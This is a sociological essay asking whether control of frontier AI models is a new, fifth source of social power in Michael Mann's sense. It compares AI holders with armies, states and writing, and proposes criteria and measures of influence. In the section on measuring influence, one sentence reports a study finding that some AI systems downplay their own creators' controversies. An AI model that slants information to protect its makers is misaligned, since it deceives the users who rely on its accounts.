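# Observable evidence that would show AI control is an independent source of social power

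## What a source of social power is, and what AI control is

A source of social power is a distinct organizational means of getting things done and getting others to comply. The sociologist Michael Mann identifies four in *The Sources of Social Power* (1986): ideological, economic, military and political. A few organizations now control frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Whether that control amounts to a fifth source is an open question.

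Suppose a company with a frontier model wants a government to drop a proposed rule, and the government does so. The company may have paid lobbyists, as an oil company would. The minister may admire its founders and believe their account of the future. An army that relies on the company may have spoken up for it. Or the ministry may need the model, know of no equal substitute, and fear losing it. Only the last explanation gives control of AI an independent role, and even there a sceptic can reply that the sole supplier of anything scarce has the same advantage.

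### Mann's four sources

In the third volume of *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann defines power as the ability to make others do what they would not have done otherwise. He calls it distributive when some people hold it over others, and collective when people gain it by cooperating. A technology can greatly increase collective power without changing distributive power. The dispute about AI is over distributive power.

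Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. The medieval Catholic Church is the usual example. The sociologist G. William Domhoff argues in *The Four Networks Theory of Power* that the Church kept enough peace among the weak states that followed Rome for private property and trade to take root. Economic power comes from organizing how people extract, transform, distribute and consume natural resources. Europe's merchants and artisans held it between about 1150 and 1250, through institutions that Mann considers more independent than those of any other civilization.

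Mann defines military power as "the social organization of concentrated lethal violence". The British East India Company, a trading firm with its own army, had this kind of power. Mann's first definition referred only to concentrated coercion. He narrowed it in a 2012 preface because an employer who threatens to dismiss a worker also coerces, and no one would call that military. By the same reasoning, an AI company that threatens to cut off a customer is not using military power.

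Political power is the centralized regulation of a territory, and Mann reserves the term for states. A European king of about 1505 exercised modest political power by administering supreme justice, regulating trade across his borders and issuing coin. Most theorists treat military power as part of political power, but Mann separates the two. In *An Anatomy of Power*, Schroeder calls this separation the most distinctive part of Mann's model.

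Domhoff stresses that Mann picked out these four sources because churches, markets, armies and states have proved the most useful organizational bases for generating power. The list does not rank human drives, and most things people badly want never give anyone power over a continent. Schroeder concludes that ideas can do nothing outside a network or an organization, and the same is true of software. A model's score on a mathematics test is therefore no evidence of power. The evidence has to include an organization and somebody who complied with it.

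Each of the four sources ties people and organizations into a power network with its own reach, so the four are not parts of one system called "society". Medieval Christendom covered many kingdoms, and capitalist markets extend across borders that limit a state's power to tax. Mann writes in *Globalization and September 11* that each network may have its own boundaries and rhythms. A new source should therefore produce a network whose boundaries don't simply follow those of an existing one, and an investigator can look for such a network.

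One kind of power can also be converted into another. Domhoff compares power with energy, which has no single basic form. Wealth can buy political influence, a religion can raise an army, and an army can seize a state. From the twelfth century, European merchants lent kings the money for larger armies, partly in the hope that war would open new markets. Conversion makes it harder to tell whether AI control is an independent source of power. Money behind an AI company does not show that its influence is merely economic, because armies cost money too and Mann still counts military power as a separate source. On the other hand, a company may earn a fortune from its model and spend it on lobbyists. That fortune is downstream wealth, meaning money an organization has because it controls AI. When the company spends it on lobbying, it is using economic power, even though that power came from controlling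 AI.

Mann argues that new power comes from interstitial emergence, in which people pursuing their own ends build networks in the gaps between established institutions, often without intending to challenge them. In a passage that a blog reprinted as *Interstitial Emergence* (2014), he takes his example from Marx, who said that the bourgeoisie grew in the "pores" of feudal society. Townspeople dealt with landowners, tenant farmers and rich peasants, treated their resources as commodities, and ended up with capitalist networks that feudal institutions did not contain. Frontier AI companies may be another case. But the bourgeoisie reorganized economic power, which was already on Mann's list of sources, rather than adding a new one. Since a new network can rely on an existing source of power, finding one in the gaps is weaker evidence of a new source than it first appears.

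### The parts of AI control

AI control is the ability to decide how to train a frontier model, who may use it, on what terms, and when to withdraw it. An AI holder is any organization with that ability, whether a company or a state body. The ability depends on four things, which different organizations sometimes control.

One part of AI control is possession of a model's trained weights, the numbers that training sets inside it. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model, while people without a copy need access from someone who has one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counted five companies in control of the leading foundation models, the general models that other firms build applications on. It named OpenAI (with its partner Microsoft), Anthropic, and Google DeepMind among the few that could afford to train at the frontier. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google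 still have the strongest public models, and they don't release those models' weights. Developers of open-weight models have given up this part of control by letting anyone download and run them.

Computing power is more dispersed. Nvidia designs the chips that most developers use, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and a few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent them out. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) correctly lists the chip firms alongside the model developers as winners from AI, but the two groups have different bargaining power. Nvidia could cut off a developer's supply of chips but could not decide what that developer's model will refuse to do, so it is not an AI holder in the sense above. A developer that rents its chips depends on a cloud company that may also be a competitor.

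The terms of access cover price, permitted uses, and which customers and countries may buy. The developer of a closed model writes most of them, but regulators and the cloud companies that resell the model add conditions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues more generally that whoever controls finance, supply chains, standards and cloud platforms can shape the terms of access without owning a model. Countries that adopt AI widely but control none of these are the most exposed.

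The last right is the right to withdraw access. A company that runs its model on servers it controls can cut off one customer, one country or everyone, within the limits set by contracts and courts. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot, because other people already have copies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes an extreme case in which the AI sector could launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country, or hurt firms it dislikes, by denying them critical applications. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but very bad, and says it would require that rivals find it hard to catch up with the leading models. Customers have little to fear from withdrawal if they can switch to a nearly equal model within a week.

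Google probably comes closest to holding all four parts. It trains models, designs some of its own chips and runs a large cloud business, but even Google relies on outside manufacturers.

### Three explanations

There are three main ways to account for the influence that AI holders have.

| Hypothesis | What it claims | What it expects to see |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | AI control yields influence that no one can trace to the holder's wealth, armed force, state authority or moral standing | AI holders get their way where organizations just as rich, well connected and respected, but without a frontier model, fail |
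| Capital | AI control is ordinary economic power | AI holders get about what the same money would buy in oil, banking or medicine |
| Amplifier | AI makes whoever already holds power more effective and creates no new power holders | The same states, companies and families stay on top, with a longer lead |

The capital and amplifier hypotheses are often conflated, but they should be kept separate. A start-up that rises from nothing fits the capital hypothesis, because capitalism has always produced newly rich people, but is harder to explain under the amplifier hypothesis. Each of the three hypotheses can also be right about different cases. A police force might use AI to do its old job better in the same year that a laboratory with no comparable history gains power over its customers.

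*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) provides part of the case for the capital hypothesis by calling AI chips a currency of economic power. A large collection of capable AI agents can rival a skilled workforce, so whoever can pay for chips can turn capital into labor. On that view, AI changes what money can buy, but money is still the source of power. In the same passage, however, power depends on how capable the AI systems are as well as on the number of chips, and it is less clear that anyone with enough money can buy that capability.

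*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the mechanism behind the amplifier hypothesis. Surveillance, prediction, persuasion and automated decision support may extend the influence of those who control the systems, without any AI acting independently. This mechanism fits a five-year-old company just as well as it fits an established state with a secret police, so it cannot by itself show that AI creates no new power holders.

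### Who has proposed something like a fifth source

Some writers on international politics have made a claim close to the independence hypothesis, but about technology companies in general. In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman claimed that a "technopolar" order was emerging, in which such companies wield the kind of power once reserved for states. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* quotes the claim and notes that governments have responded by pursuing "digital sovereignty", meaning more control of their own over data and infrastructure. In Mann's terms the companies' power cannot be political, since only states regulate a territory from a centre. It must be one of the other three sources or something new, and the term "technopolar" does not specify which.

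GZERO Media, Bremmer's own outlet, has since argued that it is wrong to frame the issue as governments against technology companies. Its article *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* points to Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump regain the presidency in 2024 and then received sweeping authority over the federal government. It warns of a danger beyond crony capitalism, in which state and technology power fuse and public institutions come to serve a narrow elite. But Musk's first step, at least, converted economic power into political power, and a fortune made in shipping might have worked just as well. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* questions whether AI is new in this respect, rejecting its presentation as a disruptive new infrastructure and holding that it "rehashes an old playbook". Törnberg and Uitermark argue in *The Ascendance Of Algorithmic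 Tyranny* that control of platforms, data and algorithms is displacing competition, but they describe this as a change in where economic power comes from, which keeps it inside Mann's existing category.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, February 2026) makes the bolder argument that certain AI systems have become a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. It does not claim that these systems are conscious or are persons. It uses a functional test, under which something counts as an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around its operations, must treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass it. A fraud-detection system that leads a bank to freeze an account would be an example. The paper rejects the amplifier view outright, arguing that the printing press and electricity strengthened existing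 actors, while AI systems now wield power themselves.

This is a claim about software, while the independence hypothesis is a claim about the organizations that control it. Either could be true without the other. A bank's customers might have to treat a fraud model as an actor even if its developer had no influence over anyone, and a developer might force a government to do what it wanted by using a model that never decided anything. *The Digital Gorilla* lists five "modalities" of power, citing Mann among others, and adds AI to the list of those who use them, so it does not add a source of power either.

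Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' own cases also weaken their argument to some degree. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade school-leavers whose exams it had cancelled, and public anger forced it to drop the algorithm and use teachers' assessments instead. An actor that officials can discard after an outcry has a weak hold on power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues partly concede this when they call AI's legitimacy "entirely derivative", meaning that it comes from the people and institutions that use AI.

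The closest thing to an amendment of Mann's list comes from the Finnish sociologist Risto Heiskala and does not concern frontier AI. In *The evolution of the sources of social power, and some extensions* (2016), he proposed six sources: natural, artefactual, cultural, economic, military and political. The "artefactual" source would treat made things as a separate source of power. In a Finnish essay, *Pitäisikö yhteiskuntatieteet avata?*, Heiskala explains that he extended Mann's model because, though broad, it remains too narrow for the most pressing problems of the age. A frontier model would presumably count as an artefact, but so would a steam engine, so belonging to this category would not show that control of AI is special.

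In *Global Powers*, Schroeder, like Heiskala, criticizes Mann for not treating science and technology as a separate source of power, yet he counts only three sources. Mann replies that science mostly serves people who hold some other kind of power. Scholars list three, four or six sources depending on what they require before calling a kind of power separate.

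## How scholars have decided that a kind of power is independent

Mann had to argue hardest for separating military power from political power. Domhoff lists the four historical reasons Mann gave in 1986. They draw on different kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

### Why Mann separates armies from states

Domhoff argues from chronology that political power is distinct from military power. The earliest states had little or no military capability. Their officials laid down rules and settled disputes, often in close alliance with religious institutions, and organized violence came later. If people ruled territories before rulers had armies, ruling and fighting cannot be the same thing. The argument depends on archaeological evidence. Kinds of power that start out separate may still merge, and Domhoff himself says that European states and capitalists later subordinated military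 networks that had once been independent.

Most states in history also failed to control all the armed force in the territory they claimed. A historian can show this just by finding out who had the weapons. Feudal lords held down their peasants with their own troops and didn't need a state to do it. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, describes 1350 to 1650 as a period when freelance mercenary companies and full-time military entrepreneurs were more efficient, unit for unit, than sovereigns. In the United States after the Civil War, corporations hired private armies to break strikes, and the largest of these, the Pinkerton Detective Agency, had more men than the US Army.

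The Pinkertons answered to whoever paid them rather than to the government. Counting armed men outside the state therefore shows that military power is separate from political power, but not whether it is separate from economic power.

Armies have also conquered territory when the states they lived in did not control them. Their leaders fought for their own benefit and took over civilizations that other people had built on trade, religion and government. Conquest without a state's orders is better evidence of independent military power than a count of soldiers, because it connects the army's own decision to a result.

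Even a state that officially controls its army usually keeps it as a separate institution, which is why officers can overthrow a government. The evidence that the army has power of its own comes from conflicts with ministers that the generals win. While the two groups want the same things, an observer cannot tell whether the generals are obedient or powerless. Open conflicts may be rare, and a long period without one could mean that the army is weak, or that ministers never dare to propose anything the army would refuse.

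None of the four reasons relies on the size of armies. Schroeder reports Mann's finding that the money and men Western societies devoted to war peaked at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, when the state was also at its largest relative to the rest of society. When two kinds of power grow together, we cannot tell from their size which depends on the other. The same problem arises with AI companies, whose technical capabilities and fortunes have grown together.

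All four reasons also concern a single pair of powers. A comparable case for AI would have to distinguish AI control above all from economic power, because the best-known holders of AI control are companies.

### How a state can have power of its own

Two years earlier, Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, had used a quite different argument to show that states have power of their own. He opposed theorists who reduced the state to something else. Marxists, liberals and functionalists saw it mainly as a place where classes and interest groups fought out their differences, while a group of mostly German-speaking writers around 1900 saw it as organized physical force. The sociologist Theda Skocpol objected that the Marxist version did not treat the state as a structure "with a logic and interests of its own". Miliband, himself a leading Marxist theorist of the state, quotes and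 accepts this objection in *State Power and Class Interests*.

Mann also begins by conceding that techniques of power are military, economic or ideological, and that the state uses all of them, "adding no fourth means peculiar to itself". He names four things that helped rulers reach into everyday life: a centrally coordinated division of labour, literacy, coinage with standard weights and measures, and faster communications. Other groups in society could use all four. Anyone who looked for a technique unique to the state would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the state's power came from some other group.

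Three conditions explain the state's autonomy instead. One is necessity. Mann argues that no complex society has lasted without some centre that makes binding rules. The alternatives are force, exchange and custom, and none is enough in the long run. Force alone soon loses its effect, bargaining over everything is inefficient, and custom doesn't cover new situations. Strangers need enforceable rules, particularly about life and property. This need gives the people who enforce the rules a potential source of power, but whether they use it depends on other things.

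States also do many jobs, and each benefits different groups. Keeping order mostly suits property owners. A war of conquest may appeal to younger sons who will inherit nothing. Roads and coinage help merchants, and redistribution keeps alive people who cannot work. A ruler can play these groups off against one another, as Louis Bonaparte did in France with industrialists, financiers, small traders, peasants and workers. All of them needed the state, but none could capture it. Yet Mann admits that "any ruthless committee chairperson" also relies on being needed and balancing factions, so this argument alone shows only that the state has the same kind of power on a larger scale.

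The decisive condition is that a state is centralized over a territory. It issues commands from a centre, and they apply only as far as its border. No other major kind of organization works this way. In Mann's example, General Motors rules the assembly of cars and some of the life chances of its workers, stockholders and customers, but not the territory around Detroit. Religions spread along lines of communication, through states and across their borders. Armies come closest to states, but soldiers can control people's daily behaviour only near their bases and supply routes. Over a far larger area they can only punish open defiance. Britain was able to send an expedition to defeat Argentina in the Falklands, and could do so again, but Mann thought it quite incapable of giving the islands a political future.

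The state's autonomy follows from this difference in organization. Groups set up or strengthen a central authority because it is useful to them. The authority needs to respond quickly, so a small, fairly permanent staff comes to make its decisions. The groups that created it are scattered and not organized by territory, and they find it harder to control than they expected. State officials can also concentrate their resources against any one group, even when society as a whole has far more. General Motors or the Catholic Church could keep watch on a state it had supported, but it couldn't do the state's job without reorganizing itself into something like a state.

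Mann sums up the sequence as "First function, then exploitation", and he gives each stage its own measure. *Infrastructural power* is a state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. *Despotic power* is the range of things its leaders can do without routine negotiation. Mann illustrates despotic power with a "Red Queen" who can have anyone's head cut off, but only if the person is within reach. Modern democracies have more infrastructural power than despotic power. They can tax incomes at source from Alaska to Florida, but their officials cannot easily overturn the distribution of power in society.

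Mann notes that a state with great infrastructural power might still be a mere instrument of other groups. Similarly, a company whose AI model runs in every ministry has enormous reach, but the ministries may still make all the decisions. Figures for how many people use a model therefore cannot show which of the amplifier and independence hypotheses is correct.

A state may have autonomy in one period and lose it in the next. Until the eighteenth century an army could march at most about 100 miles without outside supplies, so emperors ruled through local notables, and land, taxes and offices kept passing into private hands. Mann (1977) argued in *States, Ancient and Modern* that states had substantial autonomy from the class structure before industrial capitalism but little afterwards.

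A power also does not have to be large to matter. In the twelfth century, the strongest European state took less than 2 percent of its country's output and could raise at most 10,000 to 20,000 men, sometimes for only 30 days. Mann nevertheless credits these "puny" states with dividing capitalism into the national segments that still shape the world. An AI holder could therefore have independent power with only a small share of the economy, and even a huge share would not prove that it did.

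### Why writing is a technique and not a source of power

Literacy is the case Mann examines most closely, and the most awkward precedent for the claim that AI is a new source of power. In Mesopotamia, writing began inside the state. Scribes at the temple storehouses of city-states used pictograms and signs for whole words to keep better accounts. Their records fixed who owned what and who owed what to the community, which tied the surrounding country more closely to the centre. The script later became simpler, with signs for syllables, but it stayed within the bureaucracy. The Akkadian empire and its successors, in the third and second millennia BC, used it to stabilize their courts and communications. At this stage writing strengthened despotic rulers, who were apparently allied in some way with property owners.

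Other people saw how useful writing was. By about 1000 BC, when alphabetic scripts and parchment became common, the state had lost its dominance. The new pioneers were peasant traders, village priests, and trading peoples such as the Arameans, Phoenicians and Greeks, who lived in loose federations of small states. Their power came to rival that of the despotic empires, so writing ended up undermining the despotism it had first supported.

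Mann thinks nearly all the techniques of power that states invent spread to the rest of society. Statistics began as information about the affairs of states and later became a tool of large corporations. Techniques also spread from society to the state. The Soviet Union built its systems of surveillance and accounting on methods that Western capitalist firms had pioneered. Mann concludes that virtually no such technique in history has necessarily belonged to either the state or the rest of society.

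Losing the monopoly is one reason to call literacy a technique, but there is another that Mann does not spell out. Traders and priests who learned to write remained traders and priests, and became better at getting what they already wanted. A trading company that wants armed force has to recruit, feed and command soldiers, and ends up with a military organization, as the East India Company did. Armed force has spread at least as widely as writing, so spread alone cannot disqualify a capability. The distinction depends on whether people who acquire the capability have to become a new kind of organization.

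By this standard, a bank that adopts an AI model to assess loans and remains a bank has adopted a technique. The organization that trains the model and sets its terms of use is harder to classify because it can alter or withdraw the model, whereas no temple storehouse could do that to the alphabet a Phoenician merchant used.

A technique that eventually spreads can still give its first holders a long advantage. Writing stayed mainly within state bureaucracies for more than a thousand years, while several empires rose and fell. If AI eventually spread, that would show that AI control was not a lasting source of power, but even a ten-year lead could matter a great deal to the people living through it.

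According to Schroeder's summary of Mann, industrial capitalism revolutionized what people could achieve collectively, and above all what states could do, but did not fundamentally change who held power over whom. Mann did not add industrial technology to his four sources of social power. Evidence that AI is a transformative technology is therefore not enough to show that it is a fifth source.

### Three disputes about the list

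The sociologist Gianfranco Poggi recognizes only three forms of power and argues, against Mann, that military power belongs under political power. Yet his book *Forms of Power* ends with a chapter on military elites that tend to use organized coercion for their own ends. Poggi and Mann can therefore agree about the facts of a coup and still disagree about whether military power is a separate source of power.

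In *The sources of social power revisited*, Mann (2006) replied to his critics that his sources are real networks of people rather than abstract categories, and that each network has emergent properties that give it some causal autonomy. On this view, whether soldiers and officials belong to different networks matters more than whether the idea of rule contains the idea of force. The reply works well for a medieval mercenary company and less well for a modern army, which a ministry pays, equips and commands.

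Mann later tried to distinguish political from military power more sharply. In an interview, *Empires, globalizations, and historical sociology* (Jerónimo 2013), he said that political power relies on "mostly non-lethal, routinized and rule-governed coercion", while military power is lethal and follows few rules or none. *The rule of war*, a post on the geographer's blog Geographical Imaginations, objected that contemporary armies are often highly bureaucratic, that law now governs much of the conduct of war, and that even irregular fighters may follow their own codes.

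The police are hard to classify under any such line. If military power means concentrated coercion, as Mann first defined it, the police belong with the army. If it means lethal violence with hardly any rules, ordinary policing falls under political power, because police coercion is mostly non-lethal and follows rules. Under the second definition, a riot squad might switch from exercising political power to exercising military power when it opens fire on a crowd, even under the same commander. Mann's sources of power are easier to tell apart in their typical organizations than in borderline cases, and borderline cases between AI control and economic power will probably be at least as hard to classify.

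Kinship raises the opposite problem, because it is a candidate that Mann left out. In *Reply to Michael Mann*, Lieven (2016) argues that a history of power that starts with the first organized societies cannot omit kinship. He accuses Mann of dismissing it as a feature of "primitive" societies, and points out that Indian parties still depend on kinship-based voting blocs at the bottom and political dynasties at the top. Lieven also says that family ties run through China's Communist Party, and he interprets Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption partly as an attempt to stop the party from becoming a hereditary elite.

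The Indian examples could mean only that kinship is a good way to win elections, which would make it a technique of political power. The Chinese example is stronger because, if Lieven is right about Xi's motives, the leaders of one of the world's most powerful organizations regard family loyalty as a rival principle and are fighting it. Lieven seems to have a good case for most of human history, but a weaker one for modern states, where a family usually needs a party, a firm or an office to have power beyond its own members. Still, the dispute shows that Mann's list of four sources of power reflects a judgment about which organizations mattered most, so the absence of AI from a list he drew up in the 1980s is no evidence against counting AI control as an independent source.

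### Five criteria

These arguments yield five criteria for calling a kind of power independent.

One test of independence is whether a kind of power can arise among people who did not already have another kind. This test comes from Mann's point about early states that had few soldiers. For AI, it means looking for people or organizations that control AI but began without great wealth, armed force, public office or a devoted following.

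One criterion is influence by its own means, which requires that people comply because of the power itself and not because of something its holder has bought or borrowed. Soldiers meet this criterion because they get compliance by threatening to kill. An AI holder that wins a concession through campaign donations fails it, even if its model earned the money.

If a kind of power is independent, its holders should sometimes win conflicts against people who are stronger in other respects. Coups are the model case. The outcome is evidence of independence only if the two sides really wanted different things.

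The holders of an independent kind of power should be able to keep exclusive possession of it over time, or at least anyone else who acquires it should have to become the same kind of organization. Literacy meets neither condition.

An independent kind of power should have its own network, which connects people in a pattern that differs from those of existing markets, states, armies and faiths. Mann's strongest argument that state power is independent uses this criterion.

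Applied to the historical cases, the criteria give mixed results.

| Criterion | Armies | States | Writing | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate origin | Yes | Yes; rule-making came before organized violence | No; it began in state storehouses | Yes |
| Own means | Yes, lethal violence | No | No | Partly, through family obligation |
| Prevails in conflict | Sometimes, in coups and unauthorized conquests | Sometimes, by dividing stronger groups | Only by strengthening groups such as traders | Disputed |
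| Exclusive possession | Other groups can arm, but only by becoming military organizations | Largely, within a territory | No | No; every family has it |
| Own reach | Yes; armies can punish people they cannot govern | Yes; it stops at the border | No; it followed its users | Yes, along lines of descent and marriage |

Mann lists states as a source of power even though they fail one of the five criteria outright, so AI control doesn't have to meet all of them. Counting the criteria it meets wouldn't show whether it is independent, because some failures matter more than others. Kinship does fairly well in the table, but Mann leaves it off his list.

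In a memo for a graduate seminar, Benson (2002), in *Interrogations #2 with EOW comments*, asked whether Mann had shown that ideology and party politics were independent enough of the dominant class to challenge the capitalist character of the state. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright commented that they did not need to be. Different kinds of power act on one another, and one kind can have effects that can't be reduced to class even if it never defeats the capitalists. Wright's best example is the national form of modern states. As he reads Mann, capitalism alone would have produced transnational states, and military rivalry helped to make them national, which had immense consequences for capitalism. Winning a conflict is therefore strong evidence of independence, but an AI holder that has never won one may still have changed what happened.

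The drawback of Wright's defence of Mann is that no evidence could count against independence if every source of power is always entwined with the others and nobody can weigh them. Matt Vidal, another student in Benson's seminar, fairly complained that Mann declares two powers too "entwined" to weigh against each other just when a reader wants to know which mattered more. Vidal called this a "cop out". Matt Nichter, also in the seminar, argued that economic relations may explain the ends for which people use armies, states and ideas, even if each of those has its own means. An AI company could likewise have leverage that no other firm has and use it only to enrich its investors. It would then meet the criterion about means but have no interests of its own in Skocpol's sense.

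### Which route is open to AI

Scholars have counted the power of armies and the power of states as independent for different reasons. Armies have a distinct means of power, lethal violence, which many kinds of organization have used, from feudal levies to guerrilla bands. States have no distinct means, but no other group can copy their form of organization without becoming a state.

It would be difficult to establish AI control as an independent source of power in the way that military power was. If a model persuades a million voters, that looks like ideological power. If it breaks into an enemy's power stations, it is serving as a weapon, and if it processes tax returns, it is helping a state to govern. If its owner threatens to cut off customers who cannot replace it, that looks like the economic power of any sole supplier. In each case an existing source of power seems to cover what happened,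 much as Mann found that the state's techniques were all military, economic or ideological. Showing that AI control is independent would require finding compliance that fits none of these descriptions, and it is hard to say what that would look like.

AI control seems more likely to become independent in the way that states did. The developer of a closed model can decide centrally how it behaves in thousands of other organizations, in many countries, and can change that behaviour everywhere at once. A state has comparable central control, but mostly within its own borders, and a multinational company works across borders but mainly directs its own employees. An AI holder might have central control that crosses borders and extends to work inside other people's organizations. It might also meet Mann's other two conditions, if customers came to find its model indispensable and if it served enough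 different groups to play them off against one another.

One objection is that companies running cloud services, operating systems or payment networks also have central control over something that other organizations use every day in many countries. If that form of organization is enough for independence, the fifth source of power would be control of digital infrastructure in general, and AI would be at most its latest example. To show that AI is special, a proponent would have to identify something that those who control AI can decide and those who run a payment network cannot, such as how a customer's work gets done or what advice the customer's staff receive.

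The other objection comes from Mann's remark that General Motors could not do a state's job without turning into something like a state. For AI, the question is whether a bank or a ministry could do an AI holder's job without turning into an AI laboratory. If the bank or ministry could download an open-weight model of nearly equal ability and run it on rented chips, the developer's position would be no more secure than that of the Mesopotamian scribes. But if it had to hire hundreds of researchers, secure vast numbers of chips and train its own model, the developer's position would be much closer to a state's.

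## Turning independence into tests that can fail

To apply any of the five criteria, an investigator needs a way to measure influence, and social scientists have argued since the 1950s about how to do that. Each measure they have proposed has a known weakness. AI adds another difficulty, because a company that controls a frontier model may owe much of its wealth to that control.

### Measuring influence

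In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl measured A's power over B as the probability that B does something when A tries to bring it about, minus the probability that B would do it anyway. In his example, the US Senate votes to raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on television and 0.1 if he does not, so the appeal has a power of 0.3. A professor who threatens to fail a student for not reading a certain book over the holidays might raise the probability that the student reads it from 0.01 to 0.99, a power of 0.98.

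It is hard to estimate how likely a government would have been to drop a proposed rule if an AI company had not lobbied against it. If the government was going to drop the rule anyway, the company had no power over that decision, however hard it lobbied. Investigators can't observe what would have happened without the lobbying, so they have to estimate the probability from similar disputes in which the company stayed out.

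Dahl also separates the base of power from its means. The base is whatever an actor can draw on, such as a president's veto, and the means is the threat or promise that puts it to use. The independence hypothesis is a claim about the base. A company could be equally likely to win a concession by threatening to withdraw a model or by threatening to fund the minister's opponents, and Dahl's number would be the same for both.

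The number also doesn't make every comparison valid. Dahl could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought it was impossible to say who had more power unless someone could justify treating the two relationships as alike. Comparing an AI company's win on copyright with an oil company's win on drilling rights raises the same problem. It would be safer to compare disputes before the same regulator over the same kind of rule.

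In practice, most researchers count wins. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by how often the Senate voted their way between 1946 and 1954. They had no record of who had worked for each bill beforehand, so they used the senators' own votes. Dahl saw that a "chameleon", who guesses what the majority will do and votes with it, would top such a ranking without having any influence. An AI company that endorses only the rules it expects to pass would score equally well. Recording when each party first backed a policy helps to expose such cases. In Dahl's hypothetical example, a corporation's president gets instant obedience to every new policy, but the head of sales turns out to have proposed each one to him first.

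US agencies publish the written submissions they receive, but these can't replace a count of wins because they record what companies told the government, not what it did as a result. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, which does not fit the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with technical material, at least through this channel. Tran and colleagues also repeat a warning that applies to every count of wins: a rule may match a group's wishes without the group having captured the regulator.

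*Basics of Studying Power* treats winning as one of four indicators of power. Domhoff considers it the closest to the formal definition of power but the hardest to use accurately, because parts of a decision stay secret and people misreport their own roles. Another indicator is who benefits. He cites research showing that Western democracies have more equal incomes where social democrats have won more seats, which suggests that the distribution of good things reflects power. But a company can gain from a decision it had no part in. If a government subsidized electricity to please steelmakers, data centre owners would gain too.

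Who holds office is easier to observe. Historians have followed the decline of Britain's landed aristocrats by counting them in Parliament, and researchers could count former AI company staff in ministries the same way. But an officeholder may have little real power. The last of Domhoff's indicators is reputation. Researchers ask well-placed observers to name powerful people, interview the people named, and repeat this until the same names keep coming up, usually within three or four rounds. Domhoff warns that publicity can bias the answers. I expect this bias to be especially bad for AI, because people who expect AI to transform the world will tend to think its makers are powerful.

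All of these indicators can miss influence that keeps an issue from coming up for decision. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) calls the practice of confining decisions to safe issues "nondecision-making." If a ministry never drafts a rule because it expects an AI company to object, the company has gotten its way, but none of the indicators will record it. The indicators can just as easily show influence where there is none. A president who sends Congress only the bills it already likes will see them all enacted, but Bachrach and Baratz deny that this gives him power over Congress.

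Geoffrey Debnam, in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions had not become a useful analytic tool and required nothing beyond the study of ordinary decisions. He has a point when officials drafted a rule and then shelved it, because shelving a draft is a decision and leaves a record. If nobody drafted a rule, there is no such record, and the best substitute is probably to compare countries that depend on the company to different degrees and see which took up the issue.

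*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems downplay their own creators' controversies, so AI may also give those who control it a new way to keep damaging information quiet. But newspaper owners have long been able to do something similar, and in Mann's terms their influence is ideological.

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A can also depend on B, as when an AI company needs a customer's fees or data.

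Emerson lists four ways to correct an imbalance of power. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger party provides, find other sources of it, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative to them. Outsiders can observe all four. For example, a government that pays for a second supplier it does not otherwise need shows that it feels dependent on the first.

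If B depends on A, A has only potential power over B. That power becomes observable when A demands something that B resists, but B may come to accept the demands and stop resisting. A's threats must also be believable. Bachrach and Baratz point out that the United States had surprisingly little power over General de Gaulle in the early 1960s, even though its nuclear weapons protected France, because withdrawing that protection would also have been a disaster for the United States. An AI company that depends on government contracts would have similar trouble threatening to stop serving the government.

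Domhoff recommends combining indicators because each has different flaws. But all four of his indicators measure how much power a company has, not where that power comes from, so an AI company could score highly on all of them even if the capital hypothesis were entirely correct. Emerson's measure is better because it is based on what B needs from A, but it applies equally well to a home builder who needs a loan, so it doesn't by itself distinguish control of AI from control of capital.

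### Separating AI control from the money it brings

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money, and selling access to one brings in more. Wealth is therefore both a cause and a consequence of AI control, which makes it hard to hold constant.

Google was rich and well connected long before it had a frontier model, so an investigator who compared AI holders with companies in general, ignoring wealth, would credit the model with influence that advertising revenue had already bought. Comparing AI holders only with companies that are equally rich today would exclude any influence that AI control produced by making its holder rich. It may even exclude the leverage she is looking for, because investors pay more for a company whose customers cannot leave, and its market value therefore partly reflects its hold over them.

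Matching on present wealth can also bias the comparison in a less obvious way. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres imagine a trial of a civics course meant to raise voter turnout. The researchers compare only students who have little interest in politics after the course. Those who took it and still have little interest are the hardest to reach, and probably the poorest. Those who did not take it include many whom the course would have made more interested. The first group may therefore vote less than the second even if the course worked.

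The same thing can happen with companies. A company that has a frontier model but is still only moderately rich may be worse run than an equally rich company without one. If it loses more disputes, AI control will look like a handicap. Montgomery and colleagues show that this bias can be any size and go in either direction. They found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had conditioned on something that the treatment might have affected.

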